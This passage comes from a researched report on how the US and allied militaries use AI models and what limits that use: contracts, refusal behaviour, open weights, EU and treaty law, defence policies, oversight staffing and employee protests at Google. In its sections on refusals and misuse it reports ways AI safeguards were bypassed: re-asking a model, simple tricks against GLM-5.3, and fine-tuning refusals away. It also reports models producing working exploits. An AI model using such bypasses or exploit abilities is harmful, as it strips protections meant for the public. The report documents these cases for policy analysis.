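An army can therefore hold a Mistral or Cohere model on its own computers, where no outsider can examine it. The French ministry has not said which of Mistral's models it uses.

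### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests. This behaviour comes from the weights, so it stays with the model on a network the developer cannot reach. Apart from the contract, it is almost the only safeguard left after delivery for a developer in Anthropic's position.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a clause in which the Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". The clause is in papers that the government released under the Freedom of Information Act, and it appears in P00003, an update to OpenAI's July 2025 contract. OpenAI agreed to the contents of P00003 in a separate document that it and the government signed on 6 February 2026.

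OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the company accepted the clause. OpenAI says the document was an early draft, and that it rejected the clause and the Pentagon removed it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.

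A Pentagon spokesman, Jacob Bliss, then said that none of the department's current contracts with OpenAI contained the wording, according to a Chinese summary of the story, 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026). That does not rule out an earlier version containing it, because the two sides amended the contract again on 27 February and could have removed a clause signed on 6 February. A draft of P00003 may also have carried the same number as the final text, in which case the signature would not show that the clause was agreed. The signed text of 6 February would settle the question, but the government has not produced one that both sides accept as genuine.

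OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the wording, so the request itself is not in doubt. The demand for as few refusals as possible makes no exception for requests that a model ought to refuse, though its purpose may have been innocent. Intelligence analysts routinely read about bombs and poisons, and a model that won't discuss those subjects is useless to them. Anthropic advertised Claude Gov in June 2025 as less likely to refuse work with classified material. Mistral likewise promises in *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* that Large 4 handles legitimate security work "without unnecessary refusals".

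Even a model with strong refusals would be a poor safeguard against unlawful targeting. It might refuse a plainly criminal order, but a request to rank a list of buildings looks the same whether or not one of them is a school. A user can also rephrase a request or try another model. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, it got past the model's occasional refusals by asking again.

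### Whether American developers keep more control

American developers do not seem to have more control than allied ones over copies of a model they have already delivered. Anthropic, like Cohere, had no access to its customer's copies. OpenAI may be an exception, if its engineers and safety systems have the access the company described.

The American developers sought more control than Mistral and Cohere, which treat the customer's freedom as a selling point. Anthropic held out for its two bans, and OpenAI says it rejected the clause on refusals. The French military might not need to negotiate for fewer refusals, since fine-tuning could remove many of them.

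The American government is pushing its own suppliers in the same direction through the "all lawful purposes" clause and Trump's June memorandum. Developers that accept both will have little more say over how the military uses their models than Mistral claims to have.

This comparison has a large gap because the evidence is uneven. Lawsuits forced the release of the American contract papers, but neither Mistral's agreement with the French ministry nor any of Cohere's government contracts is public. The French agreement may contain strict oversight rules or call for a model that rarely refuses requests.

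### How far open models trail closed ones

The independence an ally gains by relying on an open model is worth less if the model is poor. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models trail closed ones. He took each open model's score on an index that combines several tests, then looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached that score.

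On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 points and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The gap depends partly on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and its lag has grown by a day each day since. Raschka also points out that the closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which uses a different index, gives an average lag of four months for January to May 2026.

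The gap between open and closed models is wider in hacking and cyber defence. Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open model for this work, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as closed models had six or seven months before. In July AISI had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Barry and AISI used different tests, so the figures do not show that open models fell further behind between July and October.

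Mistral is further behind than these headline figures indicate. According to KIberblick, Large 4 scored 26 points on another general index at its release, when two Chinese open models had 32 and the best closed model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had 59. The Centre for Future Generations had earlier put Mistral's models six to twelve months behind the leading American and Chinese ones. Large 4 does better at programming. It narrowly led the open models on one test with 19.7%, though Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46%.

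So a European ministry that wants the smallest gap has to use a Chinese model. Moonshot could not switch off a copy on an air-gapped computer, and the copy could not send anything back to China. But the ministry would still have to trust a model whose inner workings nobody fully understands, and depend on a Chinese company to publish the next version. The Centre for Future Generations warns that Europe would be replacing one dependency with another. Ergo avoids that problem but widens the gap by about three months, and Amazon or the American government could still end the supply of new versions.

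The lag may matter less than it seems, because many allied forces would not otherwise be using the newest closed model. If Simon Grimm is right that no European force is publicly known to use the best American models in operations, a model six months behind could improve on what they have. It could also be cheap. One long simulated cyberattack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At the developers' list prices, it would cost roughly $46 with GLM-5.2, Z.ai's earlier model, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The lag matters more in a contest between hackers, where six months is a long time.

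### Chinese military researchers and Meta's Llama

A developer that publishes a model's weights makes them available to rival militaries as well as allied ones. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the Chinese army's leading research academy, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama for military use. They described the adapted model, ChatBIT, in a June 2024 paper. They had trained it further on military dialogues so that it could answer questions and help process intelligence.

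Meta said the researchers had broken its licence's ban on military use, but it could not take the model back. It also played down the importance of a single, outdated version. That was reasonable, since newer versions of Llama were available by then and a research paper is not evidence that Chinese soldiers ever used ChatBIT.

Within days, Meta changed its rules to let American national security agencies and their contractors use Llama, and in 2025 it extended the permission to several European and Asian allies and to NATO. The ban had therefore held back customers who respected it without stopping the Chinese researchers. Meta did not say that the Reuters report had caused the change, and may already have been planning it.

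Open models now spread mostly from China to other countries. Chinese developers publish the strongest ones, and the Centre for Future Generations notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on a model from Alibaba.

### What open weights do to the risk of misuse

Publishing a model adds danger because it gives people outside the army access to it. The army that asked for the model could do as much harm with a private copy. AISI describes the risk of publishing models with dangerous abilities as persistent and irreversible.

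Sources disagree about how well those safeguards work before anyone removes them. In Mistral's tests, which use direct requests, Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious requests about hacking, the highest rate among the open models it measured, and GLM-5.3 refused 87%. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple tricks defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same tricks failed against protected versions of Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells closed models. But an earlier evaluation by the safety nonprofit SaferAI also found weak safeguards in GLM-5.2, which refused none of the tasks SaferAI set in offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety,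 it didn’t*.

Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could study security fixes for the Firefox browser and produce working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can use the same abilities to protect their systems. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint warning about AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can restrict powerful hacking tools to friendly users.

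This weakens the objection to Mistral's openness, at least for now. Criminals who want an open model for hacking already have Chinese ones, and two of those score higher than Large 4 on the cyber index that Mistral cites. Withholding Large 4 would inconvenience European companies and public bodies more than attackers. The argument would fail if Mistral caught up with the best closed models, as its supporters in government hope, because attackers would then have a more capable model than any other open one.

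A private copy of a model can protect a ministry's independence nearly as well as published weights, provided that the contract lets the ministry keep, alter and move the model, as Cohere's Aidan Gomez recommends. Published weights also let outsiders examine the model for themselves. One AISI team relies partly on open weights for its research, and independent researchers have found weaknesses in open models that the developers had not reported.

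Open weights give outsiders only limited information about a model. The European Open Source AI Index found no information about the data that Mistral used to train Large 3. If the French forces fine-tune a model on secret material, researchers who test the public version will be testing a different model from the one soldiers use. An independent evaluator would need a security clearance and access to the ministry's copy to test the soldiers' version.

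## Which rules limit military use of the models

When a model runs on computers that its developer cannot access, three kinds of rules still limit how a military can use it. The law binds the state, but most AI laws contain exceptions for the armed forces. A defence ministry's own policy is usually more detailed, but the ministry can change it. The developer's usage policy is binding only as far as the contract makes it so.

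### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers any kind of organisation, including private contractors as well as armies. The same article says the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security.

The recital that explains the exemption describes it more broadly than the word "exclusively" suggests. Recitals guide courts but aren't binding. Under this one, a system sold for civilian use falls outside the Act when an army adopts it, even unmodified (European Union (2024)). A military system comes under the Act if somebody later uses it for policing or humanitarian work. A company that sells one product for both civilian and military use has to comply with the Act, but this doesn't stop an army from using the product.

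The exemption therefore depends on what the system is used for. Mistral has to meet the Act's requirements, such as documentation, for the general-purpose models it offers to the public. Those requirements don't govern what French soldiers do with the models, and a version Mistral makes only for the armed forces ministry probably falls outside the Act.

The European Union's *Recital 24* gives two reasons for leaving defence out of the AI Act. The EU's founding treaties reserve national security to the member states, and public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for regulating AI in military operations. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026 to simplify it, left the military exemption unchanged, though it rewrote two other paragraphs of the same article and added a new one.

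European judges could still narrow the Act's national security exemption. According to Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover, and other EU laws may apply where the Act does not. In 2020, for example, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a government cannot escape EU privacy law merely by citing national security when it orders telephone companies to hand over data. An intelligence agency's model may therefore be exempt from the Act while privacy law still restricts how the agency gets data for it.

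The EU's European Defence Fund may not pay to develop lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over attacks on people, though it may fund defences against them. This rule covers only research and development that the fund supports, so it does not apply when a government buys a similar weapon with its own money.

### International treaties

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the EU, Britain and the United States signed it that day. The convention does not cover national defence, so it does not apply to an army's targeting software. States also need not apply it to national security activities, such as a security agency's use of surveillance software, on the understanding that these activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the state's own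 democratic institutions.

Older laws restrict military use of the models more than newer ones do. The European Convention on Human Rights binds France and Britain and has no blanket exemption for their armed forces or spies. In 2021 its court ruled that intercepting communications in bulk can be lawful, but only if an independent body authorises it at the outset and someone supervises it throughout. The law of armed conflict also applies to every attack, whatever software is used to plan it. Commanders must distinguish civilians from fighters and call off an attack if they expect it to cause excessive civilian harm.

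Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", in some or all circumstances. The requirement applies when a state studies, develops, buys or adopts one. France, Britain, Canada and South Korea are parties to the protocol. The United States signed but never ratified it, though Pentagon policy has required legal reviews of new weapons since 1974.

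This difference matters less in practice than it sounds, because Article 36 lets each state review its own weapons and does not require it to publish the results. It does matter if a government wants to drop the reviews, because the Pentagon could change its policy on its own, whereas France would have to break or leave a treaty.

Article 36 is also hard to apply to language models. A missile that picks its own target is clearly a weapon, unlike a program that translates manuals. States have not agreed whether software that ranks buildings for a commander to bomb, which falls between the two, counts as a means or method of warfare. Even if it does, reviewers would have to decide whether each new version of the model needs another review.

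### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile that locks on after launch, attacks only the targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected.

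Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and must pass realistic tests, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) explains. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the armed forces receive them. Exceptions include some human-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attack. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

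The directive therefore sets up a procedure and bans nothing outright. When it came out, an official told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". That is hard to reconcile with a Pentagon official's statement to NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". A person always decides to activate the weapon, but under the directive's definition, an autonomous weapon can then engage targets without anyone approving each one.

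Its coverage is the bigger problem for language models. The Heinrich Böll Foundation describes Claude, running inside the Maven system, as suggesting target coordinates and ranking strikes during the American and Israeli attack on Iran, which reportedly hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Many people were working at once, so that total does not show how long anyone spent checking a target. But as long as an officer approves each strike, the weapon is at most semi-autonomous and the senior review does not apply, even if the officer adds little to the model's suggestion. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system, which would close much of this gap.

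On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum also reversed several oversight requirements from the Biden administration.

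The lawmaker was Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona. In his letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. He warned of friendly fire as well as harm to civilians, so even someone who cares more about winning than about law could share his objection.

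A revision could also tighten the rules. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for clearer definitions, and notes that some weapons could already act alone but are limited to semi-autonomous use only by doctrine and policy. Rewording the policy could therefore change how those weapons are used in battle without any new engineering.

A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but the panel's approval does not make them law. A provision drafted for Congress would require the defence secretary to tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days about any waiver of the directive, and to give the reason and expected duration.

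### Britain's JSP 936 and the other allied policies

Britain's policy covers more software than the Pentagon's directive. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) applies to weapons and also to software that recognises objects in surveillance images, tools that propose plans to commanders, and language models used in personnel work. It would therefore cover a British equivalent of Claude's work in Maven. It leaves out ordinary office tools such as Microsoft Copilot when the material they produce carries little risk.

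Teams must take legal advice when a project begins and assess its ethical risks. They must identify everyone the system affects, including civilians and the targets of military action. AI that contributes to physical attacks gets special attention, as do novel and contentious uses. If the risk is high enough, the team must refer the project to the ministry's AI policy unit, and the decision can go up to ministers.

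JSP 936 also requires the armed forces to withdraw a system that is causing severe harm or behaving outside acceptable bounds, and to keep it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it. Each major part of the ministry must send a yearly statement of ethical assurance to the second permanent secretary, one of its most senior civil servants, with evidence that auditors can check.

These rules are demanding on paper but allow some flexibility. A team that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it after assessing the added risk, and senior officers may trade ethical risks against military effectiveness if they identify and manage those risks. The ministry also accepts that nobody may be able to explain why a model reached a particular decision, and relies on testing to measure how well the model works overall. On human control, JSP 936 calls for "context-appropriate human involvement",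 which leaves as much room for interpretation as the American phrase.

In October 2026, ministers gave no sign that they planned to replace this approach with binding rules. When asked how Britain was working with others to regulate military AI, the Foreign Office minister Uma Kumaran listed UN discussions, NATO principles and "practical risk-reduction measures", according to UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026).

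France's limit is firmer but applies to fewer systems. In 2021 the defence ethics committee, which advises the armed forces minister, rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, meaning machines that could change their own mission or rules of engagement with no human in command. It accepted lethal weapons with some autonomy, which may identify and engage targets within limits of time, place and purpose set by a commander. France's position therefore does not require a person to approve every shot. The committee also wanted France to keep researching autonomy, partly to defend itself against enemies with fewer scruples. In June 2026 the armed forces minister decided to treat defence AI as an essential security interest. That decision dealt with purchasing and expertise, and the announcement set no new limit on autonomous weapons.

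Canada has published less. Its 2017 defence policy committed the armed forces to "maintaining appropriate human involvement" in the use of lethal force, and its 2024 strategy for AI in defence promised responsible use. Neither document requires a senior review like the American one or yearly statements like the British ones.

South Korea's general AI law took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's, it exempts AI developed and used solely for defence or national security. The clearest public statement of the country's approach to human control is the non-binding blueprint for military AI agreed at a summit in Seoul in 2024, which calls for appropriate human involvement.

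The American, British, Canadian and South Korean texts all rely on some form of the word "appropriate", which has no agreed definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that states have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon either. A government can therefore change its practice a good deal without breaking its promise.

### What the developers' own policies exclude

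OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when it dropped the phrase. Its general usage policy of October 2025 still prohibited developing, buying or using weapons, and allowed national security and intelligence work only with the company's approval. In 2018, Google adopted AI principles that excluded weapons, as well as surveillance that violates international norms. It removed both exclusions in February 2025, five months before its Pentagon contract. In its current principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, and its generative AI policy still forbids tracking people without their consent.

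These public policies bind ordinary customers. A defence ministry negotiates its own terms, so OpenAI can ban the public from using its models for weapons while selling to the Pentagon. In *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy, of the Council on Foreign Relations, reports OpenAI's claim that its deal included all the safety terms Anthropic had sought, plus extra guardrails. The Heinrich Böll Foundation says OpenAI agreed to "any lawful use".

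The contract language OpenAI published in February 2026 bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare did not depend on the Pentagon's rules in this way.

OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when the parties signed it, so a later, looser directive would not change its terms. The published language does cite the directive's January 2023 version. But that version already permits autonomous weapons that pass the senior review, and the Pentagon can ask for new terms when the contract next comes up for amendment.

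Mistral and Cohere also publish usage policies, which require customers to obey the law, but licences and contracts matter more for armies. The Apache 2.0 licence on Mistral's Large 3 does not restrict military use. Mistral has not published a list of uses that its agreement with the French armed forces excludes. Arthur Mensch's statement that choices about use are not the company's business suggests that any such list would be short.

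Cohere bans commercial use of Command A, but this doesn't restrict military use, and its government contracts are secret. The public documents therefore show that the two American companies used to have stricter policies, but not whether the French or Canadian military contracts are stricter than the American ones.

### Two requests in four countries

The table shows who could refuse two hypothetical requests and who outside the unit would probably find out about each. In the first, an officer wants a model to analyse bulk data on the country's own citizens, such as phone locations and social media posts, and flag people for investigation. In the second, another officer wants a model to select targets and pass them to armed drones without a person approving each one.

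| | Citizens' data: who could refuse | Citizens' data: who would know | Targets: who could refuse | Targets: who would know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Pentagon lawyers; a court, where the law requires a warrant | The inspector general and congressional committees, if they ask or someone tells them | Commanders and lawyers; three senior officials for most new autonomous weapons | The reviewing officials; Congress, if the Pentagon reports it |
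| France | The prime minister, and in some cases the highest administrative court | An independent intelligence commission | Commanders, legal advisers and the minister | The ministry |
| Britain | A minister and a judge, for the intelligence agencies; ministry lawyers, for the army | The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, for the agencies | Commanders, the ministry's AI unit and ministers | The second permanent secretary, through yearly statements |
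| Canada | The signals intelligence agency itself, which the law bars from targeting Canadians; military lawyers, for the army | An independent review agency | Commanders, legal advisers and the minister | The defence department |

The developer is not in the table because, in all four countries, it would seldom learn of an individual request and would have to refuse in advance, through its contract.

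#### The request for citizens' data

American law is most permissive where the government buys the data. A court normally has to approve a search of someone's private messages, but data brokers sell phone locations to anyone. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought such data, some of it about Americans, and did not believe it needed a warrant. Pentagon rules limit what the department's intelligence agencies may collect and keep about Americans. A department lawyer could refuse a request for such data under those rules, but no judge reviews the request if the lawyer approves it.

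Dario Amodei worried about this gap, and a contract can add to the law here. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it had amended its agreement to rule out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. Enforcing this limit depends on somebody noticing a breach.

French intelligence services, including those in the armed forces ministry, need the prime minister's authorisation to use surveillance techniques, and an independent commission gives its opinion first. If the prime minister overrides a negative opinion, the case goes to the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court. French law allows algorithms to scan communications data for signs of certain threats, but each algorithm needs authorisation. The officer's request could therefore be legal in France, but the commission would know about it. The commission has the most control when a service collects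 data, and less when an analyst runs a new model over data the service already holds.

British intelligence agencies need a warrant to keep and examine large datasets that mostly concern people of no interest to them. A minister signs the warrant and a judicial commissioner must approve it. Since 2024, the checks have been lighter for data that people would hardly expect to be private. Only the intelligence agencies can get such a warrant, so an army unit would need some other legal basis. Data protection law has exemptions for defence, but under JSP 936 the unit would have to seek legal advice and would probably have to refer the request as a contentious use.

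In Canada, the Communications Security Establishment, the signals intelligence agency under the defence minister, may not direct its activities at Canadians or at anyone in Canada. The army's intelligence work rests mainly on the government's traditional executive powers and internal directives. In 2018, a committee of parliamentarians urged the government to consider passing legislation to govern that work. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency can examine the activities of both, though usually only after they have taken place.

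France and Britain thus have a stronger outside check on their intelligence agencies than the United States has on purchased data. That check comes from surveillance laws they passed before they had military contracts for language models, not from how they deal with AI developers. The laws would apply equally if the model were American.

#### The request to select targets

The second request is subject to fewer outside checks. No judge in any of the four countries approves military targets in advance, and the AI laws do not apply. In the United States, the three senior officials would have to approve the drones as a new autonomous weapon unless an exception or a waiver applied. In Britain, the team would have to treat the project as one that contributes to physical attacks, and ministers might make the final decision.

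The French committee's opinion would allow the request if a commander had set tight limits on the area, time and kinds of target, but would count against it if the machine could change those limits. The committee has no veto, and it and parliament might not hear of a particular operation. A Canadian commander would have to decide what "appropriate human involvement" means with much less published guidance. Article 36 also requires France, Britain and Canada to review the weapon's legality, but only each government sees its own result.

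In all four countries, a soldier must refuse an order that is plainly criminal. That protection depends on a soldier seeing the target before the attack. If a model selects the target and the drone fires without approval, no soldier can refuse that particular attack. Responsibility falls on whoever activated the system and set its limits, but that person can refuse only before activating it, when the targets are still unknown.

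European armies also have reasons to move in this direction. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, an August 2026 paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends delegating more authority so that forces can strike faster and on a larger scale, while keeping robust legal and ethical safeguards. Delegation gives the decision to more junior people with less time, which makes "appropriate" involvement harder for their superiors to check.

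### Whether anyone checks

A policy limits military use of AI only if someone has the time and authority to enforce it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that the Pentagon office overseeing the responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Lawyers, testers and commanders also enforce the rules, but three people cannot follow much of what a department of the Pentagon's size is doing.

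Each of the British defence ministry's main organisations has named a senior officer for responsible AI, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). By the time of the report, an ethics panel with members from universities, industry and civil society had met ten times and reviewed draft policy and real cases. The panel advises the ministry but does not approve projects.

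There is less evidence about how well the British system works day to day. Thomas reported in November 2026, citing the response to a freedom of information request, that the Ministry of Defence keeps no central record of where staff use AI in policy documents and leaves individuals to verify what the AI produces (*UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*).

The finding shows that the ministry relies on the user's own judgement for at least one common use of AI, and that officials could not easily tell Parliament how much of their policy advice a model helped to write. It may not show a breach of JSP 936. The policy requires staff to label documents made with AI, but it does not cover low-risk work with ordinary office tools or require a central register of such documents. Because the finding concerns paperwork, it is also no evidence that the ministry has lost track of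 AI in weapons or intelligence. The yearly assurance statements would be a better test of oversight, because they are supposed to cover the weapons and intelligence systems where a mistake could kill someone.

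## Whether employees object, and what their objections change

A developer's employees can refuse to build something that the law allows, and they can warn the public about it. The country they work in may not be the country whose military uses their work. Google DeepMind, for example, is American-owned but has its headquarters in London, and its staff object mainly to American and Israeli military work. People who compare how American and allied militaries work with developers often miss this distinction when they assume that employees are a weaker check outside the United States because engineers at European and Asian developers protest less.

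### Google's staff, from Maven to the 2026 letters

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to analyse drone footage with AI, partly to help find targets, and Google became a supplier. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the work in 2018, and several resigned. Managers first defended the contract, then decided not to renew it and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The protest left Google wary of any project for the American defence industry, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

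Google gave up little, because the contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at the start and the Pentagon did not retaliate. By 2026 Google had dropped its weapons pledge and accepted a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the Anthropic dispute had shown how much a company could lose by refusing the Pentagon's terms.

That dispute set off a new round of letters. The Decoder reports that more than 100 of Google's AI staff asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to adopt Anthropic's two red lines for Gemini. A public letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided" asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse the same two uses. It had about 225 signatures at first and nearly 900 by 10 March, when Fortune (2026) reported that employees of rival companies had also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

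In late April, Google staff urged the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in a different letter to keep its AI out of all classified military work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes the letter's warning that AI systems can centralise power and make mistakes. Close to 600 people had signed when news of the coming deal leaked, and about 1,000 a week later. Some of them had probably signed the earlier letter too, so adding the totals would overstate the number of protesters.

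Google signed the deal anyway. The agreement says Google's models are "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't oblige the Pentagon to do anything. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, thinks Google must also remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. He thinks OpenAI's contract protects somewhat better against surveillance, though OpenAI has published only a small part of it. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the Google deal, publicly called it "shameful".

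Fewer Google employees signed the 2026 letters than signed the Maven petition, but that may not mean that fewer objected. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs across the industry had made staff more cautious. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues had never heard of the deal, because Google had not clearly told them about it.

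### DeepMind's staff in London

Several people have left Google over its military work. *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reports that a director resigned in June. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, followed in early October. He told the BBC that Google seems unable to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and can see little of how the Pentagon deploys it. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes the BBC's report, including an unnamed employee's remark that some colleagues were resisting while others thought a company that big would never change.

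Sofia Liguori's resignation on 20 October drew the most attention. She is an Italian research engineer who worked on routing electricity more efficiently through power grids. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that when she joined in 2023, she knew nothing about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government. After returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, and a senior manager refused. She says the company deleted articles she posted on internal channels if they contained the word "genocide". Google says its work for Israel is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks.

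Liguori stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public in April, taking sick leave and holiday. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), many AI researchers have quit over fears that AI will turn against humanity, whereas Liguori objected to what Google was already doing.

She also broke a clause in her contract that barred her from ever criticising the company. In early November a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticise it. This concession could make later protests more visible, but it does not alter any military contract.

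Other staff have stayed and are trying to form a union with a legal right to negotiate for them. Their campaign began in February 2025, when Google removed its weapons pledge. Computer Weekly reports that they want Google to stop supplying AI to the American and Israeli militaries, restore the pledge and set up an independent ethics body. They also want each employee to have the right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

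In May 2026 DeepMind employees in the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted by 98% to ask Google for union recognition. Only union members voted, and CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) does not give their number. Google rejected the request on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, the public conciliation service. The talks failed, and John Chadfield, a CWU official, later said that management had treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise".

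On 12 November the CWU and another union, Unite, applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that decides whether an employer must recognise a union. They asked it to confirm that they have enough support for a ballot that would bind Google. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED, quotes Google's reply that it had "acted in good faith from the outset" and had listened to opponents of the union as well as supporters.

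On 1 December, Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the staff ballot was coming soon. She says the union would represent 1,200 employees, while WIRED puts the number at about 1,000, all in product-focused roles. Steinhorn may be counting the whole London office, and WIRED only the jobs named in the application. A simple majority of those who vote would be enough to win, but the organisers hope more than half the office will take part, which would make the result harder for Google to dismiss.

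The process could be slow. The same union applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025, and the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) ended the case without recognition more than a year later. Unite and the CWU had already applied at Google's British company. The committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) dates from November 2025, and Google still had no recognised union in Britain in May 2026.

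Even a clear victory might not give staff a say over military contracts. If the committee orders a British employer to recognise a union, the law requires the employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. DeepMind's management argues that its customers and projects fall outside those subjects, and on the usual reading of the law it is right. The unions themselves asked to bargain only over those three subjects in an earlier, wider campaign that grew out of layoffs and complaints about pay, according to Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched*. A union could press Google to discuss more, and Google could agree, but a strike over the company's choice of customers would be legally risky. British law protects strikers when the dispute is mainly about matters such as working conditions or the allocation of work. A demand for the right to refuse particular projects comes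 closer to that definition than a demand to cancel the Pentagon contract, so it may be more achievable.

### Protest in South Korea, Japan and Europe

In the allied states themselves, some of the best-known objections to military AI have come from outside the companies.

KAIST, a leading South Korean technical university, opened a centre for military AI in February 2018 with Hanwha Systems, an arms manufacturer. That April, more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries announced a boycott organised by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales. They would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with it until it promised not to develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. KAIST's president made the promise, and the researchers called off the boycott within a week. But he also said the university had never planned to build such weapons, and it kept the centre.

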